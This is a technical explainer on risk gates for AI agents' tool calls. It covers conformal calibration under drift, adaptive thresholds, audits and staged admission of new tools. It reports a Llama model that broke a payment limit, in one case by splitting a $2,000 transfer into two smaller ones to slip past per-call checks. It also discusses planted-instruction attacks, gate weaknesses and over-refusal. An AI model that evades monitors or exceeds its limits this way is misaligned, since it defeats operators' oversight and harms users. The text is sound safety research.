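*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) adapts the method to agents under drift. It calibrates on whole runs, each including the user's request, every tool call and its result, and the final answer. Only complete runs need to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

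Measuring the share of steps that are harmful can make an unsafe agent look safe. If an agent takes 20 actions and leaks a password with one of them, only 5% of its actions are harmful, but the run has failed. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions. A gate calibrated on the rate of harmful steps met its target, but in three of four reported settings, as many runs ended in harm as with no gate.

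ToolChain-CRC gives each step a risk score S between 0 and 1 and combines them:

run score = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

The gate accepts a run if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by repeating the search or asking a person. Steps scored 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 give a run score of 0.14. Fifty steps each scored 0.01 give 0.39, so the gate may stop long runs mainly because they are long.

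To allow for drift, the method gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current ones:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−dᵢ/h)

Here dᵢ is the distance between run i and the current runs, measured on features such as the pattern of tool calls, and h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Uneven weights leave less usable evidence, which the effective sample size measures:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

With equal weights, 500 runs count as 500. If 100 of them get five times the weight of the other 400, n_eff falls to 279.

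A drift margin then estimates how far the true risk could exceed the target:

margin = L·D + √(ln(m/δ) / (2·n_eff))

D is the distance between the average features of the current runs and the weighted average features of the old runs. L is the rate at which failures changed with distance in earlier data, m is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance of error. The first term allows for drift and the second for sampling error.

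Finally, an alarm accumulates evidence that failures exceed the target, using the same kind of betting test as the checks on audited outcomes. Opoku and Banahene suggest checking the alarm after each tool call, so that it can stop a run before the final answer.

### How well it worked

Opoku and Banahene set a target of 8% and made retrieval and tools less reliable partway through each test. The table shows the share of runs after the change that were both accepted and failed, with the intervention rate in brackets.

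| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, no drift weighting | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated stress test | 10.4% (75.1%) | 0.4% (81.3%) | 0.3% (85.2%) |
| Retrieval from public question-answering data | 31.7% (45.1%) | 0.0% (68.4%) | 0.0% (68.6%) |
| Working agent with simple tools | 35.5% (56.4%) | 22.9% (–) | 5.5% (86.4%) |

In the first two tests, nearly all the improvement came from scoring the whole run. Weighting led to more interventions but prevented little further harm. Only the third test clearly supports weighting, and the agent in that test searched public text and used a counting tool, without a commercial language model or real users.

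An operator can use the drift margin as a warning but not to certify a threshold. In an audit of the stress test, the margin's median after the change was 0.675, more than eight times the target of 0.08. Adding it to the target gives an upper limit of about 75% on a risk that was actually 0.3%. Sampling error alone can also exceed the target. The working agent had an average effective sample size of about 321. With 20 candidate thresholds and δ at 0.1, the sampling-error term is 0.09, so no threshold could meet the conditions of the paper's theorem.

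The first term can also be too small, because two sets of runs can have the same average features and still differ a great deal. D would not have changed when the company in the earlier example connected its online shop to a test database.

The alarm has a different problem, which is that it needs outcomes during deployment, because its evidence comes from runs that were accepted and then failed. An automatic check might supply those outcomes within seconds, but an expert audit won't finish before the agent's next tool call.

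ToolChain-CRC also assigns a loss of zero whenever the gate intervenes. That makes sense when the gate withholds a wrong answer, but not when an agent deletes a database at its third step and the gate stops it at the fifth. Yu and colleagues count all harm before the stop, which suits tool-using agents better. They calibrate by replaying old runs up to the first action the gate would have rejected. The replay is accurate only if the gate gives the agent no warnings before that point, since a warning could change what the agent does next.

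### Joint and conditional risk

The 8% target covers runs that are both accepted and harmful, as a share of all runs. An operator might easily read it as a limit on how often accepted runs fail. The two are related by

conditional risk = joint risk / share of runs accepted

If 5% of all runs are accepted and harmful, and the gate accepts 20% of runs, then a quarter of the accepted runs are harmful. The working agent's joint risk was 5.5%, comfortably within the target, but the gate accepted only 13.6% of its runs, so about 40% of the accepted runs were harmful.

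Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend controlling joint risk when there is a fixed budget for total harm, and conditional risk when only low-risk cases should go through. They give procedures for both. The basic conformal rule can't control conditional risk directly because it requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises, and a higher threshold can lower conditional risk by admitting many harmless runs.

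Joint risk and conditional risk differ little when the gate seldom intervenes. For example, Score A's threshold of 0.05 gives a joint risk of 0.30% and a conditional risk of 0.32%. The gap grows after a large shift, when the gate starts stopping most of the agent's work.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a quick check of whether a conditional target is feasible. If a fraction μ of all cases are harmful, a gate has to withhold at least

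(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, however good its score. At least 91% of the working agent's runs failed after the change, so a conditional target of 8% would have required stopping about 91% of runs. The gate stopped 86%. In the running example, suppose a new agent model raises the rate of harm to 9.8% and the operator wants at most 0.3% of allowed calls to be harmful. Even a perfect score would send 953 calls a week to review, nearly all of the reviewers' capacity of 1,000.

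A single overall limit can also allow a high rate of harm in a rare kind of call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sets separate thresholds for the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment and the body of an email. In the paper's tests, fields that named a target made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall limit of 1% could allow about 8% of them to be corrupted. Similarly, if 200 of an agent's 10,000 weekly calls are production deletions, an overall limit of 0.3% could allow 30 of them to destroy data.

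Each limit needs its own labelled data, since the smallest target the rule can meet with n labelled actions is 1/(n + 1). A 1% limit on deletions requires at least 99 labelled deletions. A random audit that selects eight deletions a week would need about 12 weeks to collect them.

### Moving the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeability. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction intervals, where it adjusts the intended error rate. Applied directly to a gate's threshold λ, the rule is

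λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where err is 1 if the gate allowed a harmful call and 0 otherwise. Each harmful call that gets through lowers the threshold, and every other outcome raises it slightly. A larger step size γ makes the threshold respond faster but also makes it jump around more. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005.

With that step size and a target of 0.3%, a harmful call lowers the threshold by about 0.005, and about 330 other outcomes are needed to undo this. If the odds of harm double in the running example, the rule would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.03 in about three and a half weeks, using 400 random audits a week. The CUSUM alarm takes about as long, but the rule also makes the correction. If harm rose to 9.8%, the rule would take less than three days.

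The guarantee comes from simple bookkeeping. Once the threshold falls below zero, the gate allows nothing, so err is 0 and the threshold rises again. It therefore never falls below −γ, which means that over any T outcomes

average of err ≤ α + (λ₁ + γ) / (γT)

where λ₁ is the threshold at the start. This holds whatever the agent or an attacker does. Starting from 0.05, the last term is 11/T. Over a year of audits it is only 0.05 percentage points, so the yearly average can't exceed 0.35%. Over a single week it is 2.75 points, so the gate could allow 12 harmful calls among the 400 audited, ten times the target rate. The yearly average would hardly show it.

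Quiet periods make a later bad week more likely because they raise the threshold. Ten weeks of audits that found no harm from allowed calls would raise it from 0.05 to 0.11, and the gate would begin to allow calls scoring 0.10. If risk then returned to its old level, the gate would be at its most permissive. Setting a maximum threshold prevents this without weakening the upper limit on average harm.

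In practice the method can do much better than its worst case. On stock-market volatility, Gibbs and Candès found that error rates over 500-day windows stayed close to the 10% target, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But they learned each day's outcome soon afterwards. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) shows that when outcomes arrive late, the long-run average still reaches its target if the longest delay grows more slowly than the number of cases. Learning the best threshold is slower when someone has to request each label. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) shows that the total loss from not knowing the best threshold then typically grows as T^(2/3), compared with the √T usually achievable with full feedback. Over a million cases, that is roughly 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constants.

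### Limits that hold at every moment

Several papers from 2026 replace the long-run average with a limit that, with high probability, holds at all times. Hultberg and colleagues do this for growing calibration data by subtracting a safety margin from the target that is large enough to cover every sample size at once. For 500 runs, a target of 8% and a 10% chance of ever exceeding it, their formula lowers the permitted number of accepted failures from 39 to 19. Their version for drift requires the operator to know how much more or less common each kind of case has become, which is rarely possible after the agent changes.

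Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, control the conditional risk as a deployment continues. They run a betting test for each candidate threshold, this time betting that the threshold is safe. Each accepted output multiplies the stake by

1 − b(y − α)

where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bet. Successes increase the stake slightly and failures reduce it sharply. The gate may use a threshold once its stake has grown large enough, and it uses the highest one that qualifies.

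Across 480 test streams in medicine, law, finance and other fields, the new method never let the failure rate among accepted outputs rise above the target. Ordinary conformal risk control also stayed within the target, but it refused every output on six of the eight benchmarks. In 160 streams with deliberately difficult orderings, the new method again had no violations, although it released nothing in nine of the 16 settings. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target at some point in 135 streams, which is unsurprising because it controls only the long-run average.

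These tests used automatic checkers that gave a definite answer for each output, and targets of 5% or more. Rare harm is much harder to certify. Suppose an operator wants to show that fewer than 0.5% of allowed calls are harmful, when the true figure is 0.32%. With 15 candidate thresholds and a 10% chance of error, even the best fixed bet would need about 15,000 audited calls, or 37 weeks. Khosravi and Huo's formula for b makes the bets tiny when the target is this low, so it would need more than a million audited calls.

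Kotte proves that a method that sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts cannot keep such a limit under arbitrary drift unless it accepts nothing. Such a gate can detect that a kind of case has become dangerous only after letting some through. The random audit includes blocked calls, so it provides some of the missing information. Khosravi and Huo also describe a version that checks only a fraction of cases.

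Kotte tested the methods on 16 moves from one dataset to another. A fixed conformal threshold and adaptive conformal inference each missed the target on 14, while a monitor that saw every outcome missed it on none. The result for the adaptive method is doubtful, however. The model answers when its reliability score is at or above the threshold, but the printed update lowers that threshold after failures, which would make the model answer more often. If the experiments used that update, they don't show how a correct version would perform.

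### Choosing between a limit and a recalibration

A direct limit suits an operator who has promised one, for example in a contract that caps the share of runs ending in harm. It also suits a scorer that ranks actions well but is hard to calibrate. Updating the intercept would not change the decisions of a gate with a direct limit, because the calls would stay in the same order and the conformal rule would choose the same ones.

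Recalibration is better when the operator can estimate losses, because a fixed limit doesn't account for the cost of meeting it. In the running example, suppose the odds of harm triple and the limit stays at 0.3%. Reviewing every call that scores 0.03 or more would still leave 45 harms in 10,000, so the gate would also have to send the 2,000 calls that score 0.004 to review. Those extra reviews would cost 2,000 units and prevent about 480 units of harm. They would also bring the total to 3,000 reviews, three times what the reviewers can handle. With recalibrated scores, those 2,000 calls have a risk of 1.2%, and the cost rule allows them.

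Using both methods makes sense when losses differ between actions and there is a firm limit on harm. If losses are equal, the operator can recalibrate the score, calculate the cost and conformal thresholds, and use the lower one. Opoku and Banahene prove that any threshold below the conformal one keeps the conformal guarantee. If losses differ, the operator can rank actions by probability times loss and apply the conformal rule to that product, after scaling the losses so the largest possible loss is 1.

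The operator should fit the calibration map and choose the conformal threshold on separate audits, because using the same calls for both can make the threshold look safer than it is. If the conformal threshold is much lower than the cost threshold, either the probabilities are still too low or the limit is stricter than the costs justify. Comparing predicted and observed harm in a fresh audit can show which explanation is right.

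## Handling new tools and unfamiliar tasks

Recalibration and direct threshold control learn from the outcomes of past actions. A newly added tool has no past outcomes, but the gate still scores calls to it.

Suppose the company in the running example adds a tool for refunding customers, and the agent starts making 200 refunds a week. The scorer's training data contained no refunds. If a refund's features resemble those of a routine database write, the refund gets a score of 0.004 and runs without review. The score looks as trustworthy as any other, even though the operator fitted the calibration map only to data from other tools.

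If 10% of the refunds are harmful, the weekly total of harmful calls rises from 100 to 120. An intercept update would multiply every call's odds by about 1.2, which would raise a refund's score only to about 0.005. A separate term for refunds would correct the score, but fitting it requires refund outcomes. The ordinary 4% audit selects only eight refunds a week, and there is a 43% chance that none of the first eight is harmful.

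### Four kinds of unfamiliar action

The value of the old labels depends on what has changed.

| Situation | Example | Value of the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or rewritten tool | The agent issues the same database query as a shell command | Full, once software translates the call back |
| New tool of a known kind | A second database client | Partial, until the tool has labels of its own |
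| New kind of effect | The agent's first tool that moves money | Almost none |
| Familiar tool in a new task | A coding agent's shell, now used to maintain production servers | Unknown, and the tool's name gives no warning |

Even a change of format can alter a gate's verdicts. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote 1,220 actions from the AgentDojo benchmark as equivalent shell commands, then compared the verdicts of 11 gates. The false-positive rate of TS-Guard, a small model trained on structured tool calls, rose from 7.8% to 29%. Three other specialised gates moved by 27 to 47 percentage points, while another hardly changed. Gates built on frontier models moved by at most 3.4 points.

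A 40-line parser fixed the problem by restoring the original format, though it wouldn't work on arbitrary code. Before changing the format or the gate prompt, an operator can rescore old labelled actions to see whether the verdicts change.

An agent's earlier behaviour is poor evidence of how it will act when a new tool lets it cause a new kind of effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 on payment requests with and without a working transfer tool. Without the tool, the model never advised breaking a $1,000 limit, but with it, the model broke the limit or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. In one case it split a $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000, each of which might pass a gate that checks calls one at a time. The bank was simulated and the model is old, so the rates may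 not apply to current agents.

### How well gates transfer

Several studies have tested safeguards on unfamiliar tools or data. The studies in this section measured detection, ranking or attack success, but none measured calibration. An operator therefore can't use them to judge whether actions given a 5% risk score still go wrong about 5% of the time.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built TS-Guard and tested it on tools that were largely absent from its training data. They trained it on one dataset of agent runs and three of the ten subject areas in another, called ASB, then tested it on the other seven areas and two further benchmarks. To measure how much the test tools differed from the training tools, they turned the tool descriptions into vectors and found each test example's nearest match in the training data by cosine similarity, where 1 means the descriptions match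 exactly.

| Test data | Average similarity to the closer training set | Unsafe steps caught | Harmless steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unseen ASB areas | 0.76 | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | 0.79 | 89% | 7% |
| AgentHarm | 0.82 | 97% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall. TS-Guard had its highest error rate on harmless steps in the test set whose tools looked most familiar. Three test sets are too few to establish a trend, but they show that similar tool descriptions don't guarantee similar error rates.

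TS-Guard can return "controversial" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". On AgentDojo, treating that verdict as permission to proceed reduced the share of unsafe steps caught from 89% to 53%. An operator would need local labels to decide how to handle "controversial" verdicts.

ReDiR, which steers the agent instead of checking its tool calls, appeared to transfer better to new tools. Before each action, it compresses the conversation so far into eight vectors and feeds them to the model. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained it on 55 tasks involving files and tested it on 295 harmful tasks in eight other tool domains, including databases, code hosting and online shops. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 0% to 6.8% of these tasks, compared with 41% to 63% without a defence.

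ReDiR refused none of 50 harmless tasks, but only 30 were in unfamiliar domains, so the true refusal rate in those domains could be as high as 9.5%. MAGE, a competing method that judges each action before it runs, had adapted to the same 55 tasks. Among harmless tasks, it refused none of 20 involving files, 3 of 10 involving databases and 2 of 10 involving the terminal.

ReDiR was much less effective against a different kind of attack. The attacks used to train it spread a harmful request over several turns, whereas AgentDojo's attackers plant instructions in tool outputs. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate only from 20.7% to 13.1% for one model and from 17.1% to 11.8% for another. A safeguard that works with new tools therefore may not work against new threats.

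The clearest case of a gate failing to transfer to new data involves answers rather than actions. In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to detect answers that the supplied documents didn't support, using 14,900 examples from six datasets. When training and test examples came from all six, the c statistic was 0.879. When they trained the gate on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, the average was 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. On one dataset it was 0.218, so the gate usually ranked bad answers as safer than good ones, which recalibration can't fix if it preserves the order of the scores.

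Part of the fall comes from comparing a pooled figure with an average of separate ones. An untrained measure, the share of an answer's words missing from the documents, also fell, from 0.761 to 0.644. Training only on examples from the new dataset gave 0.675 with 100 labels and 0.685 with 200, so the recovery was modest.

An operator shouldn't expect 100 labels to be as useful for an action gate. In most of these datasets, about half the answers appear to have been bad. If 1% of an agent's calls are harmful, the operator would have to audit about 5,000 calls to find 50 harmful examples.

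Liu and colleagues recommend leaving a gate trained on other data switched off until an audit shows that its ranking and thresholds work on the new data. Switching off an action gate would let every call through, so the equivalent precaution is to ignore its score for the new tool and escalate every call.

### Recognising unfamiliar calls

The gate has to recognise a single unfamiliar call before the call runs, so it can't rely on tests for population shift, which compare large groups of calls. The simplest method is to count how many audited calls in the fitting data had the same tool, kind of effect and environment (test or production) as the new call. If there are too few, the gate ignores the score and applies the rules for unfamiliar actions.

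A tool's identity should include its version and a hash of its definition, since a vendor can change what a tool does without changing its name. The gate also needs to record which team made the request and which system the call affects, so that it can catch familiar tools being used for new tasks. In the Claude Code stress test, for example, the tools were ordinary shell commands, and the miss rate was high.

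Very fine categories would make almost every call unfamiliar, so the operator should separate calls only where the likely damage or the chance of a mistake differs. Text similarity can supplement the count, but it should only add restrictions, because a tool that deletes drafts and one that deletes customer records may have almost identical descriptions.

### A provisional severity

Until the operator knows how often a new tool causes harm, the gate can rely on how much harm one call could do. That depends mostly on whether the tool can change anything, whether staff can undo the change, how much money or sensitive data is involved, and how many people or records the call could affect. CASEL's consequence score, described earlier, uses similar metadata.

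The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool come with hints about whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. Its defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as destructive. Applications must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplies the tool.

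Many tools have no hints. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools in which 26% had none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 sampled tools. A model can fill some of the gaps. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a system labeled risks from metadata alone, and its labels agreed with human labels 83.6% of the time. Agreement was weaker on questions that depend on the tool's code, such as whether the tool cleans untrusted text.

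A tool's hints can also be wrong. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the wider registry, had no enforced human approval by default. If every application asked the user for approval unless a tool's hints described it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining cases are destructive tools whose hints wrongly mark them as read-only or non-destructive.

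No single severity fits a general-purpose shell, because the damage depends on the command. *LEANGUARD* classes shell commands among the tools whose effects it can't determine. *POLAR* estimates reversibility by looking for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. In *POLAR*'s tests, the agents' average task reward improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. If the operator can't establish a call's effect, it is safest to assume the call is irreversible.

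An unfamiliar call's probability of harm could be as high as 1, and a review costs 1 unit. Under the cost rule, the gate can therefore allow the call without evidence only if the possible loss L is below 1. All other unfamiliar calls start with review. The losses in the table are illustrative.

| Provisional severity | L | Threshold | Clean audited calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public data and sends nothing private | 0.5 | – | 0 |
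| Changes a scratch file | 5 | 20% | 14 |
| Makes a change that staff can undo with some work | 20 | 5% | 59 |
| Moves money or contacts outsiders | 100 | 1% | 299 |
| Causes irreversible damage to many people | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

### What a run of clean calls proves

The last column comes from a short calculation. If a fraction p of calls are harmful, the chance that n independent calls are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

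upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The upper bound on the harm rate is just below 5% after 59 audited calls without harm, and just below 1% after 299. Since the threshold is 1/L, the operator needs about 3L audited calls without harm to reach it.

If experts labelled every refund and each came from a separate task, 59 refunds would take about two days, 299 about a week and a half, and 2,995 about 15 weeks. Limiting the damage is often quicker than proving that a tool is safe. If a cap on the refund amount reduced L from 100 to 20, the requirement would fall from 299 clean calls to 59.

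The test often rejects acceptable tools. A tool with a true harm rate of 1%, well below the 5% threshold, has only a 55% chance of producing 59 clean calls. The operator could instead plan for 93 calls and allow one harmful call, which gives the same upper bound and raises the chance of passing to 76%. But the operator has to choose the plan in advance. Stopping if the first 59 calls are clean, but continuing to 93 if one is harmful, raises the chance of accepting a tool with a 5% harm rate from 5% to 7.5%.

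Testing many tools also increases the chance of at least one mistake. With 20 tools, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 59 to 117 clean calls per tool.

### Borrowing from similar tools

An operator can reduce the number of audits by assuming that a new tool resembles older ones. Suppose about 1% of calls to similar tools are harmful. A Beta(1, 99) prior expresses this as if the operator had already audited 100 calls to the new tool and found one harmful. After h harmful calls in n audits, the estimated rate is

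(1 + h) / (100 + n)

After 50 clean calls, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 149), with a 95% upper bound of about 2.0%. Without borrowing, the bound would be 5.8%, so the 2.0% figure depends heavily on the prior. The prior alone gives an upper bound of 3.0%, so a gate using it would admit a tool with L at 20 before anyone had audited any of its calls.

Borrowing from another tool's record is dangerous if the new tool is of a new kind. Suppose the operator pools refunds with database writes, which contribute one harmful action in 100, and five of the first 50 refunds prove harmful. The observed rate for refunds is 10%, but the pooled estimate is only 6/150, or 4%, so a gate with a 5% limit would still allow them. If 10% of refunds continued to be harmful, the operator would have to audit about 80, eight of them harmful, before the estimate reached 5%.

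A mixture prior allows for the comparison being wrong. In the table, it gives 80% weight to Beta(1, 99) and 20% to Beta(1, 9), which has an average rate of 10%.

| Evidence from the new tool | No borrowing | Beta(1, 99) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls: upper bound | 100% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 50 clean calls: upper bound | 5.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 harmful calls in 50: estimated rate | 10% | 4.0% | 9.2% |

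The mixture works almost as well as borrowing fully from earlier tools when the new tool really is similar, and it adjusts much faster when it isn't. Someone still has to choose the weights by judgement, so it makes sense not to borrow at all for the agent's first payment tool.

No prior can correct for early calls being easier than later ones. Suppose staff first use the refund tool for small, undisputed refunds, and 299 audited calls are clean. Later, a fifth of refunds involve disputes, and 10% of those are harmful. The overall harm rate is then at least 2%, although the audit's upper bound was below 1%. If the audit had included 20 disputed refunds, all clean, the upper bound on their harm rate would have been 14%. The operator should therefore keep a separate count for each type of refund and let the gate allow only the types that have passed.

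### Admission in stages

For the refund tool, with the cap keeping L at 20, a plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the gate does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs refunds only on a copy of the system, with invented customers | The tool works and its effects match its description |
| Full review | Escalates every refund | 59 clean calls, from different tasks and several users |
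| Limited use | Allows small, undisputed refunds and escalates the rest | 299 clean calls of the allowed type |
| Ordinary use | Scores those refunds with a term fitted to their own labels | – |

The operator can admit disputed refunds later, with a separate count. If a call is harmful and the plan did not allow for it, that type of refund goes back to full review and its count restarts. Once the tool is in regular use, it needs its own calibration chart.

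Reviewing every action works only if the reviewers catch the harmful ones. Anthropic's paid testers showed that reviewers' approvals are also poor labels, so experts should supply the labels for the count.

User reports can help the gate learn a company's own rules. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns reported mistakes into written rules and gives the relevant ones to the gate's model. In simulated deployments of five to ten days, the average F1 score on three benchmarks rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels, the average still reached 0.917.

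LiSA calculates a cautious lower bound on a general rule's reliability to avoid relying on the rule too early. With the default threshold of 0.55, a rule needs about five correct uses and no mistakes before LiSA relies on it. A rule that lets an agent act without review needs much stronger evidence. By the same calculation, showing that it is right at least 95% of the time takes 58 correct uses and no mistakes, almost the same as the 59 clean calls above.

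The simulation also reported every mistake the gate made, which real users won't do. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown calibrated control over the balance between wrong permissions and wrong refusals. User reports can be a source of rules, but they can't replace the random audit.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing everything unfamiliar would prevent harm from new tools but also block useful work. In tests of *LEANGUARD*, agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no gate, 68.9% when the gate denied forbidden calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it explained each denial. The completion rate with explanations wasn't significantly different from the rate with no gate.

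Mou and colleagues found a larger benefit from explanations on AgentDojo. A GPT-4o agent completed 27% of its users' tasks without a gate, 21% when a gate using TS-Guard stopped the whole task after detecting an attack, and 43% when the gate explained the problem and let the agent continue. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time whether the gate stopped the task or explained the problem. An explanation can also help an agent find a way around a rule, so the operator should check what the agent tries next.

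Blocking actions by tool type is especially wasteful because people use sensitive tools for ordinary work. *StepGuard* (2026) reports in its error analysis that harmless uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6% of the gate's false positives.

Asking a person about every doubtful tool has a similar problem. Under the rule that Yao and colleagues examined, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% among tools that an automatic check had flagged but reviewers judged harmless. The extra prompts could tire users, who might then miss the important ones.

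In the running example, the reviewers can review 500 more calls a week. They can take on one new tool that makes 200 calls a week, but three such tools at once would add 600, so the operator should introduce new tools one at a time.

Users may also respond to a strict gate by switching it off. With no gate, the 120 harmful calls would cost 2,400 units a week. A gate that allowed every refund would reduce the total to 1,500, and a stricter one that sent every refund to careful reviewers would reduce it to 1,300. But the strict gate would cost more than the lenient one if it led users to disable it for more than about 18% of calls, spread evenly over all risk levels. The operator should therefore track both how many harmful calls each new restriction stops and how often users bypass the gate after it is introduced.
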